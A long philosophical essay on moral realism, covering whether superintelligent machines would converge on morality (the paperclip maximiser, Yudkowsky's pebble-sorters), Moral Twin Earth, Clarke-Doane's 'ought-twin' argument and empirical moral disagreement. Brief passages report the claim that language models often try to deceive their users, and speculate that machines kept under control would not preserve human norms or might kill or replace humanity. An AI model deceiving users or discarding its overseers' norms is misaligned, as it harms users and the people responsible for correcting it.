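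Müller and Cannon imagine an immensely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. They also suppose it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine that could reach the first two conclusions could not reach the third.

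Häggström replies that the machine can consider any thought that we can, but that intelligence also includes not accepting what is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", then killing everyone isn't bad when it doesn't change the number of wins. If "bad" means "violates the Ten Commandments", the machine can agree that killing everyone is bad, but it would probably respond "Yes, but so what".

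Häggström also explains why reflection might not change the goal. Suppose the paperclip maximiser asks itself whether it would be better to protect ecosystems. Its only standard for what is better is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. One exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximiser changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips.

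This suggests a weakness in the comparison with human reflection. The adult who lets the child win cares about both the child and chess, and she revises one aim in light of the other. The paperclip maximiser has no other final goal to appeal to. Reflection could change its mind only if reason itself provided a standard that didn't come from any of its goals, and Kantians and Humeans disagree about whether reason can do that.

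Häggström admits that his reply doesn't settle this. He assumes that a machine could keep a fixed goal forever, which is false if there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and obey, so his argument is partly circular. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that a machine might gain moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone who relies on it must defend it. Externalists have offered a defence that doesn't depend on any facts about computers.

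A machine that did obey the moral truth might not spare us either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of this possibility. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that felt more of it, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently.

### Predictions of moral convergence

Some recent writers ask which goals advanced machines are likely to have rather than which are possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a paperclip maximiser could exist and that a machine could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it, but argues that such a goal would not last. As the machine's understanding of the world changed, it would have to keep translating the everyday idea of a paperclip into new terms, while competing with machines that didn't have to. The essay predicts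 that the machines that win this competition will increasingly value intelligence itself. A commenter objected that ants have been very successful without much intelligence.

If the essay's prediction is right, paperclip maximisers may be rare, but the surviving machines will converge on intelligence rather than kindness. That would not help a realist show that the machines would discover moral truth. Nor would it show that intelligence is what matters most, since selection could have produced the agreement whether or not it was correct, as it could have among the hive people.

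In *Dialogue*, a written exchange from 2026, the AI researcher known as Davidad claims that something closer to moral discovery has already happened. He thinks leading language models grasped what it is to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stopped merely reflecting human values. He argues that this happened because the most efficient way to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. His partner in the exchange replies that neither humans nor language models have yet discovered such a general concept of goodness, and that the models give contradictory answers depending on how people ask.

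Davidad agrees that the models often try to deceive their users and don't reliably act on what he thinks they have grasped. If he is right about what they grasp and how they behave, the models are better evidence that intelligence brings moral understanding than that understanding guarantees motivation. But a judgment internalist could say that a model which wasn't moved at all had learned to predict our moral judgments without making any itself. We can't tell from the models' behaviour alone which description is correct.

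In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) thinks machines might come to share our values because they discovered the same moral truths, or because morality evolved among them in a similar way. She doubts that this would happen while we controlled them by force, because they would not want to preserve norms we were using to suppress them. This is a prediction about motivation, and a machine could resent how we used a moral truth while still recognising it as true.

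Other writers doubt that even human beings will converge in their moral views. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* judges it "pretty unlikely" that most people will eventually settle on the best understanding of ethics and be motivated to act on it. It treats the moral agreement reached so far as only weak evidence that they will.

*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, also from April 2026, defines a moral endpoint as a point from which no further progress is possible, judged by that point's own standards, and suggests that there are at least two. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might consistently conclude that life should not exist anywhere, while someone who thinks that the joys of life outweigh its sorrows might want the universe to be full of it. Facts about which policies work could rule out many other outlooks, but perhaps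 neither of these. The essay's case for more than one endpoint rests on the suspicion that there are no universally compelling arguments. But because an endpoint only has to be satisfactory by its own standards, the paperclip maximiser may have reached one already, and a realist can still say that the maximiser is wrong.

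## Two communities that use "right" for different things

A mind that no argument could persuade may not disagree with us. Suppose the paperclip maximiser uses "wrong" for whatever reduces the number of paperclips. When it says that killing people isn't wrong, it means that killing people doesn't reduce the number of paperclips, which doesn't contradict our belief that killing people is wrong. Step 2 requires a mind that rejects our claim, so a mind that only rejects a different claim in the same words doesn't count.

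Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about gathering pebbles into correct heaps. The pebble-sorters approve of heaps of 7 or 13 and reject heaps of 8, but they can't explain why. Three thousand years ago a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries educated people came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they eventually scattered all these heaps, including Biko's original. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

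A heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime. The pebble-sorters don't know this, and one of Yudkowsky's readers admitted that he had missed it too. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. Some of the pebble-sorters' philosophers, the Heap Relativists, infer from the long history of disputes that nothing makes a heap of 91 incorrect. They are mistaken, because 91 was divisible by 7 even when everyone admired Biko's heap. The two warring countries were asking the same question, although neither could have stated it, so the philosopher could settle it for both with his two heaps.

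Most pebble-sorters are sure that a sufficiently intelligent machine would immediately see which heaps are correct and build only those. Yudkowsky is making fun of people who expect such a machine to see what is moral and do only that. We know that 91 isn't prime, but we feel no urge to scatter heaps of 91 pebbles. Similarly, if we asked the pebble-sorters to leave a heap unfinished and feed a starving child, they might understand everything we told them about the child and still go back to their pebbles.

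### A fixed standard

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes that "right" works for us much as "correct" works for the pebble-sorters. It refers to a standard that we can apply but can't write out. The standard includes people's survival, their happiness, their control over their own lives, and much else. It also includes the moral arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, so our present opinions only approximate it.

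To show how people could use a standard without being able to state it, he imagines a mind that automatically sees every group of objects as having one of five looks, depending on the remainder when their number is divided by 5. A group of 17 would look like a group of 2. Someone with this mind might wrongly suppose that the look was an extra ingredient in things, like electric charge. But 17 and 2 would still leave the same remainder, and anyone who thought that 17 went with 3 would be mistaken.

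He also compares "right" with "sexy". "Sexy" can describe a relation between an admirer and the person admired, so that what is sexy varies with the admirer. It can also name one particular taste, and then what is sexy stays the same whoever the admirer is. Yudkowsky uses "right" in the second way, as the name of one particular standard. If someone slipped you a pill that made you want to kill people, you might call killing "right", but it wouldn't be right, because the word as we now use it names a standard that counts deaths against an act.

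*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) makes the same point with two calculators. One works out what 2 + 3 is, and the other works out what it will display when somebody presses 2, + and 3. The second can never be wrong, since any number it displays is the correct answer to its question. Yudkowsky thinks people who wonder what is right are like the first calculator, because if they were only asking what they were going to decide, they couldn't decide wrongly.

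This also gives Yudkowsky an answer to Moore's argument about defining "good". He says nobody can see the whole standard at once, so we can still wonder whether things with a given natural property are good. If we could write out the whole standard and substitute it for "good", the question would become whether A is A.

The philosopher Toby Ord asked what determines the standard. He imagined a woman, Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. He asked whether Mary, when she wonders what she should do, is asking what would maximise her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky answered that her standard includes both her present concern and her openness to the arguments, and that "should" refers to what these would lead her to value, which may well be everyone's pleasure. His view is therefore closer to that of philosophers who define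 reasons by what an idealised agent would want than the calculators suggest. The main difference is that he starts from Mary as she is now, so a pill she takes tomorrow can't change the answer. He also concedes that she might reach different conclusions if she heard the arguments in a different order. In that case her "should" may not refer to a single standard, unless she can find moral grounds for preferring one order to another.

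If Yudkowsky is right, the disbelieving paperclip maximiser may really be the indifferent one. Once we had sorted out the translation, it could agree that killing us was wrong in our sense and still kill us. So describing an alien with strange values isn't enough to establish step 2. Step 2 could still be true, because a designer could put a trapdoor in a mind that uses "wrong" exactly as we do.

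### The charge of relativism

One reader of Yudkowsky thought he was a relativist without realising it. On this reading, each person has a set of ethical concerns, and whether an act satisfies them is objective, but nothing makes one set more correct than another except the standards of the sets themselves. Another reader agreed, and added that this position is technically called moral anti-realism.

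Yudkowsky's best reply is a thought experiment about a pill that makes people want to kill. If a community's attitudes determined what is right, killing would become right in a community where everyone had taken the pill. Yudkowsky says that it would still be wrong. He also imagines three people who find a pie, one of them a psychopath who insists on having all of it. Yudkowsky holds that the fair division is a third each, regardless of which of them you ask, and that the psychopath isn't interested in fairness.

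The dispute is partly about the word "relativism". Once "right" names a particular standard, whether an act meets it doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, so Yudkowsky's view seems to satisfy the definition of robust realism. But our psychology explains why the word names that standard rather than one about prime numbers. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that he can't offer a morality that would move every possible mind. Anyone who hoped for a standard that also had authority over the pebble-sorters will find his view as disappointing as relativism.

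He can at least reject the complaint that, on his view, we save children only because it is the human thing to do. The reason to save a child is that she will live and be happy. Being human explains why we respond to that reason, but it isn't part of it.

A harder problem is that the same move might dissolve disagreements we want to keep. If aliens with different values are answering a different question, perhaps people with different values are too. A slaveholder could then tell an abolitionist that each of them was correct about what he himself meant by "right". Yudkowsky answers that human minds are similar enough to share a standard, so the slaveholder was wrong by his own standard. That similarity is an empirical assumption. If two people didn't share a standard, Yudkowsky would have to say that they weren't contradicting each other, even if they seemed to be.

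### Hare's missionary

R. M. Hare had used an example of this kind in *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book, which translates one of their words as "good". He finds that they apply it to bold people who collect many scalps, whereas he applies "good" to gentle people who collect none. If such a word meant only the qualities shared by the people it is applied to, the islanders' word would mean something like "fierce". The missionary could then agree that the best scalp-collectors were "good" in the islanders' sense, and he and the islanders would have nothing to argue about.

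Hare thought that the two sides plainly had something to argue about, and that the grammar book was correct. Both sides use their word to commend people, but they disagree about whom to commend. On his view, commending is the core of the word's meaning, and the qualities people commend can vary from place to place.

Hare's view gives the opposite verdict to Yudkowsky's on the pebble-sorters. When they call finishing the heap correct and we call feeding the child right, they and we are recommending acts that nobody can perform at the same time, so we disagree. But Hare takes the disagreement to be mainly about what to choose. It doesn't give the anti-realist an example of a mind that denies a moral fact, because in Hare's view moral judgments don't primarily report facts.

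### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalist realists can't accept Hare's explanation as it stands, because they think "good" and "right" refer to natural properties. They have to say which properties, and what connects the words to them. Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists, adapted a theory that philosophers had developed for words like "water". On his theory, a word refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. A simpler theory of this kind, given in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), is that "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates our praise and blame.

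The theory works well for "water". Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water, and that people there call "water", but that has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Most philosophers agree that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, because those are the substances each community has dealt with. If a visitor from Earth pointed at a Twin Earth lake and said "That isn't water", and a local said "Yes, it is", both could be right.

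Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar case against Boyd in the early 1990s. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to guide their choices, to reason about well-being and to criticise one another, but a different property regulates their use of each word. Suppose that for our word "right" the property is producing the most happiness, and for theirs it is following a principle one could will everybody to follow, which is Kant's test of duty. Boyd's theory then implies that the two words refer to different properties, just as the two words "water" refer to different substances.

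But suppose that killing one innocent person would save many others. We say the killing is right, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. We seem to contradict each other, unlike the visitor and the local at the lake. If we do, our word "right" and theirs must be about the same thing, so Boyd's theory is wrong about moral words.

Jörn Sönderholm argued in 2013 that our intuitions about the case are unreliable. Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. David Copp looked for other ways a naturalist could avoid the problem. Horgan and Timmons replied in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000) that his attempt only showed how deep the difficulty was.

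In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen argues that Boyd's theory already avoids the problem. Boyd requires the causal links to let people learn more about the property as they keep reasoning. If both communities keep reasoning without bias and their views converge, they were probably talking about the same property all along, and at least one of them had a poor theory of it. Boyd likewise says that Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

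If their views never converge, at most one community is approaching the truth about goodness, and something must explain why the other isn't. Perhaps "good" plays a different role in the other community's life, or its beliefs started too far from the truth, or its methods don't work for this subject. Väyrynen thinks that adding any of these details makes it unclear whether both communities mean the same thing by "good". One of them may be reasoning very well about another property, which he calls "quoodness".

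This makes the intuition look less secure than Horgan and Timmons supposed. But when we imagine the two communities arguing about whether to kill the innocent person, they still seem to disagree in some way, even if their words refer to different properties, and the realist has to explain that disagreement.

### How the two words could share a meaning

Some realists turn Hare's insight into a theory of reference, on which the role of "ought" in guiding action determines what the word refers to. Ralph Wedgwood, for example, holds that judging that you ought to do something commits you to planning to do it, and that "ought" refers to whatever makes this a correct way to plan. On this view, the Twin Earthlings' word refers to the same property as ours because it has the same role, so at least one community is mistaken.

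It is hard to explain how the role selects one property. Producing happiness and passing Kant's test could both guide a life. To say that only one of them makes a plan correct, we have to use a normative word, and a Twin Earthling using his own word for "correct" might pick the other. Wedgwood can reply that the Twin Earthling's word means the same as ours, so the Twin Earthling would be wrong, but this reply relies on the theory in dispute.

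Another proposal, reference magnetism, comes from the work of David Lewis. Some properties mark deeper similarities than others, and a word tends to refer to a deep property that roughly fits its use, even if people often misapply the word. People who called pyrite "gold" were still talking about gold, because no natural kind contains just gold and pyrite. Mark van Roojen has suggested that moral words may refer to moral properties in a similar way. If so, "right" could refer to the same property on Earth and Moral Twin Earth, the deepest one that roughly fits both uses, and one or both communities would be misapplying the word.

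We can use chemistry to confirm that gold is a deeper kind than gold-or-pyrite. It is much less clear how anyone would show that rightness is deeper than its rivals, and a naturalist who thinks rightness is a complicated mixture of natural properties has particular reason to doubt that it is.

Both proposals preserve the disagreement, but they also bring back the problem of the unpersuadable mind. If that mind means the same thing by "right" as we do, it rejects the same claim we make. A realist who explains Moral Twin Earth in this way therefore has to resist the main argument at step 3, by denying that the mind's refusal to accept the claim makes it arbitrary.

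The remaining option is to accept that the two communities are talking past each other. People can have a serious dispute without contradicting each other, so this is less odd than it sounds. Two officials might agree about everything a darts player does and still argue about whether she is an athlete, because a grant depends on the answer. Similarly, we and the Twin Earthlings might both speak truly about the innocent person and still be in conflict, because we want to kill him and they want to stop us. Väyrynen notes that philosophers disagree about whether genuine disagreement requires both sides' words to have the same reference.

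### Williamson's answer to Street

Street thinks that realists give up realism if they accept that a community's attitudes determine which natural property its word "good" names. On this view, the word still names that property when people talk about situations where attitudes are different. So if our word names the property N, we can truly say that N would still be good if everyone's attitudes changed. But a community with other attitudes can say the same about its own property, N*. Street objects that no standard independent of everybody's attitudes determines whose sense of "good" is better.

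According to Clarke-Doane, Williamson asks in *Good as Usual* why this should be a problem. If the two communities don't disagree, both may be stating truths that are independent of anyone's mind. Their attitudes determine only which property each community talks about, as happens with every word. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, Williamson (2021) gives the example of E = mc². If we all started using the numeral "2" to mean three, the equation would express something false, but the laws of physics still wouldn't depend on us. He adds in *Good as Usual* that N and N* may not be on a par, since the communities could still argue about which of their words marks the more natural distinction.

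Williamson has a general reason for thinking moral properties are nothing special. He holds that every meaningful predicate, however complicated, corresponds to a property, because logic and mathematics work best on that assumption. He also holds that two sentences express the same state of affairs if they are true in the same possible situations. So if torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, its being wrong is the same state of affairs as 7 being prime, since both hold in every possible situation. Williamson calls this "strange, but true". He accepts that there are great differences in how we use the two sentences in thinking, but he sees this as a difference between words, not facts.

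Williamson seems to be right on Street's own definition, which requires only that some evaluative truths hold independently of our evaluative attitudes. But Street makes the same complaint as Yudkowsky's readers, that both communities may be stating truths and we still want to know which truths to live by.

### Ought and ought-twin

Clarke-Doane grants Williamson nearly everything and turns the complaint into his own argument. Suppose that the only way to save five people is to kill one, and that we ought to do it. Suppose also that we ought-twin not to kill the one, where "ought-twin" is his name for a different property. He thinks that even if we knew all this for certain, as a visitor to Moral Twin Earth might, we would still have to decide whether to kill the one.

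We ought to do what we ought to do, but that reply doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. Every such question has a matching answer in terms of ought-twin.

| Question | What we ought to do | What we ought-twin to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to kill the one | Kill him | Let him live |
| Which standard to consult | Consult what we ought to do | Consult what we ought-twin to do |
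| What to intend, once we know the answer | Rationality requires intending to kill him | Rationality-twin requires intending not to |

Moore's open question was about the gap between natural properties and goodness, while Clarke-Doane's is about the gap between knowing what we ought to do and settling what to do. Clarke-Doane's question doesn't depend on which property anyone's "ought" refers to. Even if conceptual roles or reference magnetism made every community's "ought" refer to one property, an expert on meaning could tell us only which property that was, not whether to kill the one.

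Ordinary conflicts between standards don't seem to go this deep. *Authoritative Normativity* (McPherson and Plunkett 2024) describes someone who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, but that it would be prudent to take the money and run. She then asks what she ought to do. She is looking for an "ought" with an authority that even morality and prudence may lack, and doesn't seem to want just another standard. Many realists think that an answer using this "ought" would end her deliberation. Clarke-Doane stipulates that we ought to kill the one in this sense too, and says that this "ought" has a twin.

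His argument doesn't show that moral claims are arbitrary in any of the four senses that step 3 might have. He stipulates that it is true that we ought to kill the one, that we know it, that nobody's attitudes make it true, and that we have most reason to do it. He thinks we could have everything realists have argued for and still not know what to do.

### Four replies

One reply is the externalist view that a person can know what she ought to do and have no motivation to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that this is beside the point, because the person in his example may be eager to do whatever she settles on but hasn't settled on anything.

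A more ambitious reply is that our normative properties are privileged because they are more natural than their twins. Clarke-Doane associates this suggestion with van Roojen and with Enoch and McPherson's *What do you mean “This isn’t the question”?* (2016), which discusses T. M. Scanlon's realism about reasons. Enoch and McPherson think that ethics can't be objective if reasons are on a par with "schmeasons", the considerations that some other community might follow instead. If reasons mark a real division in the world and schmeasons don't, the two are not on a par.

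Clarke-Doane asks whether calling a property natural is itself a normative claim. If it isn't, he can't see how naturalness bears on what to do. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word happens to pick out a deeper property, because all the food its members like contains a certain chemical element. Nobody would infer that that community had better taste. If calling a property natural is a normative claim, then the twin properties are natural-twin, and we have to decide which kind of naturalness to follow.

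A defender can say that this example is unfair, because nobody expects "tasty" to mark a deep division, whereas a robust realist thinks that reasons do. Clarke-Doane accepts that scientific inquiry aims to speak truly in a very natural language, so scientists with strange concepts could miss something even if everything they said was true. Perhaps the Twin Earthlings miss something about what matters in the same way. But the comparison only shows that their description of the world would be worse than ours. To derive a reason for killing the one, Enoch and McPherson also need the natural division to have authority over action, and Clarke-Doane's question is about that authority.

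Realists could also deny that twin properties exist. Williamson can't easily do this, since he thinks there is a property for every predicate. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to hold that few properties exist but that normative ones are among them. He thinks denying twin properties wouldn't help anyway, because even if ought had no twin, we could still ask whether to be guided by it. He quotes Simon Blackburn's remark that "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

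Clarke-Doane regards as perhaps the most fundamental reply that there is no gap between knowing what we ought to do and deciding what to do. Wondering whether to kill the one just is wondering whether we ought to, so anyone who knows that we ought to has finished deliberating. Clarke-Doane asks what it means for this knowledge to "settle" the matter. If it states a fact about how knowledge is related to decisions, then there is also a relation of settling-twin, and the same problem arises again. If it expresses a commitment to act, the regress stops, but then a commitment rather than a fact has ended our deliberation.

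This regress resembles the one in Lewis Carroll's story, where Achilles keeps adding premises but the Tortoise never draws the conclusion. However many premises there are, the reasoner still has to make the inference. Perhaps deciding is like that. A realist could then agree that no fact makes our decisions for us, and say that the moral facts only had to determine which decision is right. Clarke-Doane can answer that many realists wanted more. Enoch, for example, argued for normative truths on the grounds that they are indispensable for deciding what to do.

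The realist can use the comparison with reasoning in another way. Clarke-Doane says that his argument works for any kind of "ought", including the one that applies to belief. So even when we know that we ought to believe the Earth is billions of years old, there is a twin standard on which we ought-twin to believe that it is young. This would leave few people wondering what to believe. They may be missing a genuine question, or coining a word like "ought-twin" may not be enough to raise one.

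Clarke-Doane thinks only non-cognitivists escape the problem, because they take the question of what to do as basic and explain "ought" in terms of it. When we settle what to do, we form an intention, and we can't both kill the one and let him live. Non-cognitivists can also explain Moral Twin Earth much as Hare explained the missionary's quarrel with the islanders.

He even doubts whether we need moral knowledge to make decisions. To decide whether to help a drowning child, you have to know that he is drowning, that you can help, and that he will die if you don't. You don't also seem to need to know that helping would be good, and someone who stopped to check would be having, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". A realist can agree that the rescuer shouldn't stop to check. But a pebble-sorter on the bank could know the same three facts and go on sorting pebbles. The realist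 will say that the rescuer sees a reason that the pebble-sorter misses, and the non-cognitivist will say that she cares about the child and he doesn't.

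## Southerners, philosophers and set theorists: disagreement among real people

The main argument requires only a possible dissenter, but real people also disagree about abortion, capital punishment and eating meat, and many past societies accepted slavery. It isn't obvious why real dissenters should matter more than imagined ones. If the possibility of a coherent Caligula doesn't make the wrongness of torture a matter of opinion, his actual existence wouldn't either.

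Real disagreement doesn't directly refute realism. Enoch considers the argument that there is no objective truth about slavery because the ancient Greeks thought it permissible and we think it wrong. But it follows only that people haven't always agreed about slavery. The Greeks who defended it may have been mistaken.

Still, real dissenters can support two arguments that imaginary ones can't. Their existence needs explaining, and the best explanation may not involve moral truth. They are also evidence about your own reliability. If someone as intelligent and well informed as you has weighed the same arguments and come to the opposite conclusion, you may be the one who made a mistake. The twin in Tolhurst's argument gives you no such evidence, because a philosopher stipulated what the twin would conclude.

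Real people are often ignorant, biased or careless, so many anti-realists look for radical disagreement, which would persist in the best conditions for inquiry. Hardly anyone has ever been in those conditions, so anti-realists have to infer how people would disagree in them from how people disagree now.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie's "argument from relativity", in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), starts from the fact that moral codes differ between societies, periods and classes. Mackie admitted that this doesn't prove there are no moral facts, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because they are speculating from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. He found this explanation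 more believable than the idea that all societies perceive the same objective values, most of them very badly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation is compatible with moral facts. Suppose monogamy really is better than polygamy. People would still approve of whichever one they grew up with, for the reason Mackie gives. He has explained both opinions without mentioning moral facts, but he hasn't shown that there are none. At most, he has added moral disagreement to the things that moral facts don't help to explain, which was Harman's complaint about them.

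An anti-realist who treats disagreement as direct evidence against realism has to say how much disagreement we should expect if realism is true. That depends on how easily people could discover moral facts. If anyone could answer a moral question by thinking about it for an afternoon, the variety of moral codes would be very surprising. But realists usually claim only that people can learn some moral facts in favourable circumstances, and most people have had to form their moral opinions in unfavourable ones.

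### How a realist can explain disagreement

Enoch reads Mackie's argument as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a detective uses to infer a burglar from muddy footprints. On this reading, Mackie argues that the best explanation of deep and widespread moral disagreement is that moral opinions reflect cultures and ways of life, not an independent moral reality, and concludes that this explanation is probably true. A realist could accept that conclusion and still believe in moral facts, but Enoch regards this as a last resort.

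He suggests that some disagreement may need no explanation, since people reason so badly that agreement is perhaps more surprising. He also thinks there is less moral disagreement than there seems to be. Two societies with the same basic values may treat their dead differently because they disagree about what happens after death. But he finds it very hard to believe that all moral disagreement comes from different factual beliefs, since teaching a Nazi about the physiology of pain would not turn him into a supporter of human rights.

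Enoch thinks realists can easily find their own explanations for the disagreement that remains. Many moral questions are complicated, and people differ in intelligence, sympathy and imagination. He finds self-interest the most powerful explanation. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that we should give almost all our money to famine relief. If they are right, it is not surprising that nearly everyone disagrees with them, because agreeing would mean either giving up most of what we own or admitting that we are terrible people.

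Self-interest can also explain why people disagree more about ethics than about mathematics. Usually nobody's way of life depends on whether a conjecture is a theorem. When people do have something at stake in a scientific question, as some creationists do, they disagree about that too. Moral opinions also tend to line up with people's interests, as we would expect if this explanation were right. Enoch says it would have been very surprising if the American South had thought slavery wrong and the North had thought it acceptable.

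This undermines the contrast Mackie drew between science and ethics. People who benefit from a way of life have a motive to approve of it, so moral codes would reflect ways of life even if there were moral facts that people could get wrong. Enoch admits that an anti-realist can accept the same explanation, for example by saying that interests shape social conventions and that conventions make moral claims true. He uses the influence of self-interest to defend realism against an objection, not as evidence for realism.

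Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. Singer's opinion goes against his own interest, and people disagree about imaginary cases in which none of them stands to gain, such as whether a doctor may kill one patient to save five. Enoch concedes that his explanations are only sketches, which psychologists and sociologists would have to fill in. He also thinks that which explanation looks best depends partly on how plausible realism was to begin with. Someone with good independent reasons to be a realist will prefer to explain disagreement by human failings, while someone undecided may find that disagreement tips the balance against realism. So he allows the argument some force, but not much by itself.

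Some realists argue that wide agreement on a subject is best explained by people converging on objective truths. Moral realists can't use this argument if there is no such agreement in ethics. Enoch denies that they need it, because he bases his own realism on what deliberation requires, but he also concedes that realism would have been somewhat more plausible with this support.

### Honour in the American South

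The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias thought psychologists had found a real disagreement that realists couldn't explain away. It concerns violence among white men in the American South, where homicide rates were higher than in the North. The South exceeded the North only in killings that arose from arguments, not in those committed during robberies or burglaries. Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attributed this to a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses his standing. On their account, many settlers of the South came from herding regions on the edges of Britain. A thief can drive off a herd in one night, so where there was little law, a herdsman needed a reputation for retaliating. According to Uskul, Cross and colleagues (2024), earlier research had found farmers more restrained and cooperative than herders, and other scholars had traced Southern violence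 to the history of slavery.

*Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments on how white male students at the University of Michigan reacted to an insult. Students counted as southerners if they had lived in the South for at least six years. Each student took a form to a table at the end of a narrow hallway. As the student walked back, an actor slammed a filing drawer, bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". Students in a control group made the same walk undisturbed.

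In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged 65% of the insulted northerners to be more amused than angry, and 85% of the insulted southerners to be at least as angry as amused. The students then wrote an ending to a story in which a man at a party tries to kiss another man's fiancée. The second experiment, with 173 students, measured cortisol, a hormone associated with stress, and testosterone, which is associated with aggression and dominance. In the third, with 148 students, each student shook hands with another actor, who rated how domineering the student seemed.

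| Measure | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, not insulted | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, not insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Dominance rating | 3.90 | 2.95 | 3.61 | 3.35 |

The third experiment also included a game of chicken. A 6-foot-3, 250-pound man walked straight at the student down a hallway too narrow for both of them. Southerners who hadn't been insulted gave way when he was 108 inches away, on average, but insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to when northerners gave way.

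Several other measures showed no effect. Insulted southerners didn't see more anger in photographs of faces, expect more violence in ambiguous stories, volunteer for stronger electric shocks or boast more about their drinking and driving. The groups were also small, with about 20 insulted southerners finishing the story in the first experiment. But the southerners were prosperous students who had chosen to leave the South, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that more typical southerners would have differed more from northerners.

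None of this shows a moral disagreement, because a man can be furious at an insult and still think it would be wrong to hit anyone. Surveys come closer, since they asked people what they approved of. White southern men approved of violence in general no more than northerners did, but more of them approved of a man who punched a drunk for bumping into him and his wife. For *Field Experiments Examining the Culture of Honor*, Nisbett and Cohen also wrote to employers across the country in the name of a job applicant who had killed someone in a fight over honour. Southern and western companies sent more understanding replies than northern ones.

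Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes how Doris and Plakias interpreted this research. They saw no sign that either group was irrational, or that the two disagreed about religion or about what counts as an insult. They also doubted that being quick to fight served southerners' economic interests. So they concluded that this disagreement would probably survive in ideal conditions, though they admitted they hadn't ruled out every other explanation.

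Their second example was an unpublished study that asked American and Chinese students about a story in which the authorities frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill many people. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say it was right. The two groups gave similar answers about how much suffering the punishment and the riot would cause.

Some critics, including Brian Leiter, questioned whether northerners and southerners really disagree about what is permissible. An employer who writes a kind letter to a killer may think the killing was wrong but forgivable. Or the two groups may share a principle and apply it to different circumstances. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) describes Nisbett and Cohen's theory as treating honour norms as a way to deter attacks. If so, a northerner might accept them for a herdsman with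 no sheriff nearby. But that wouldn't explain why southerners still approve of the punch in a town with a police station, unless they think the police are ineffective against drunks.

Fitzpatrick replies that most moral judgments are quick, emotional reactions that people haven't reasoned their way to. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people condemn consensual incest between siblings even when they can't say what is wrong with it. Many realists think reflective equilibrium is the way to discover moral truths, but neither the employers nor the students had gone through that process. So we don't know whether they would still disagree if they had.

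That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't give a realist any reason to expect agreement. It is also hard to say when someone has reflected enough. If the realist sets the standard so high that no real person meets it, no study of real people could count against her view.

### Philosophers

Leiter thinks moral philosophers are better evidence, since they come closer to ideal conditions than anyone else. They know one another's arguments, have spent years thinking about them, and still divide into utilitarians, Kantians and others. Bourget and Chalmers's survey shows this division. About 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology (the family of views that includes Kant's), 31% towards consequentialism (which includes utilitarianism) and 37% towards virtue ethics.

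Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* that it is too early to draw conclusions from this. Religion dominated moral thinking for most of history, much as it held back science before the scientific revolution, and people have worked on ethics without it for only a short time. This is a reason not to despair of agreement, but it includes no prediction that could fail, since a philosopher could give the same reply in 2084 if the disagreement persisted.

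A realist can also point out that philosophers disagree mostly about theory. Kantians and utilitarians give different accounts of why torturing people for fun is wrong, but they agree that it is. She can hold that we know many particular moral truths even if we never know which theory explains them, just as someone can know that bread is nourishing without knowing any chemistry.

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. She applied this to hotly contested questions such as capital punishment and eating meat, and concluded that many of our beliefs about them aren't knowledge. Her argument doesn't require ideal conditions.

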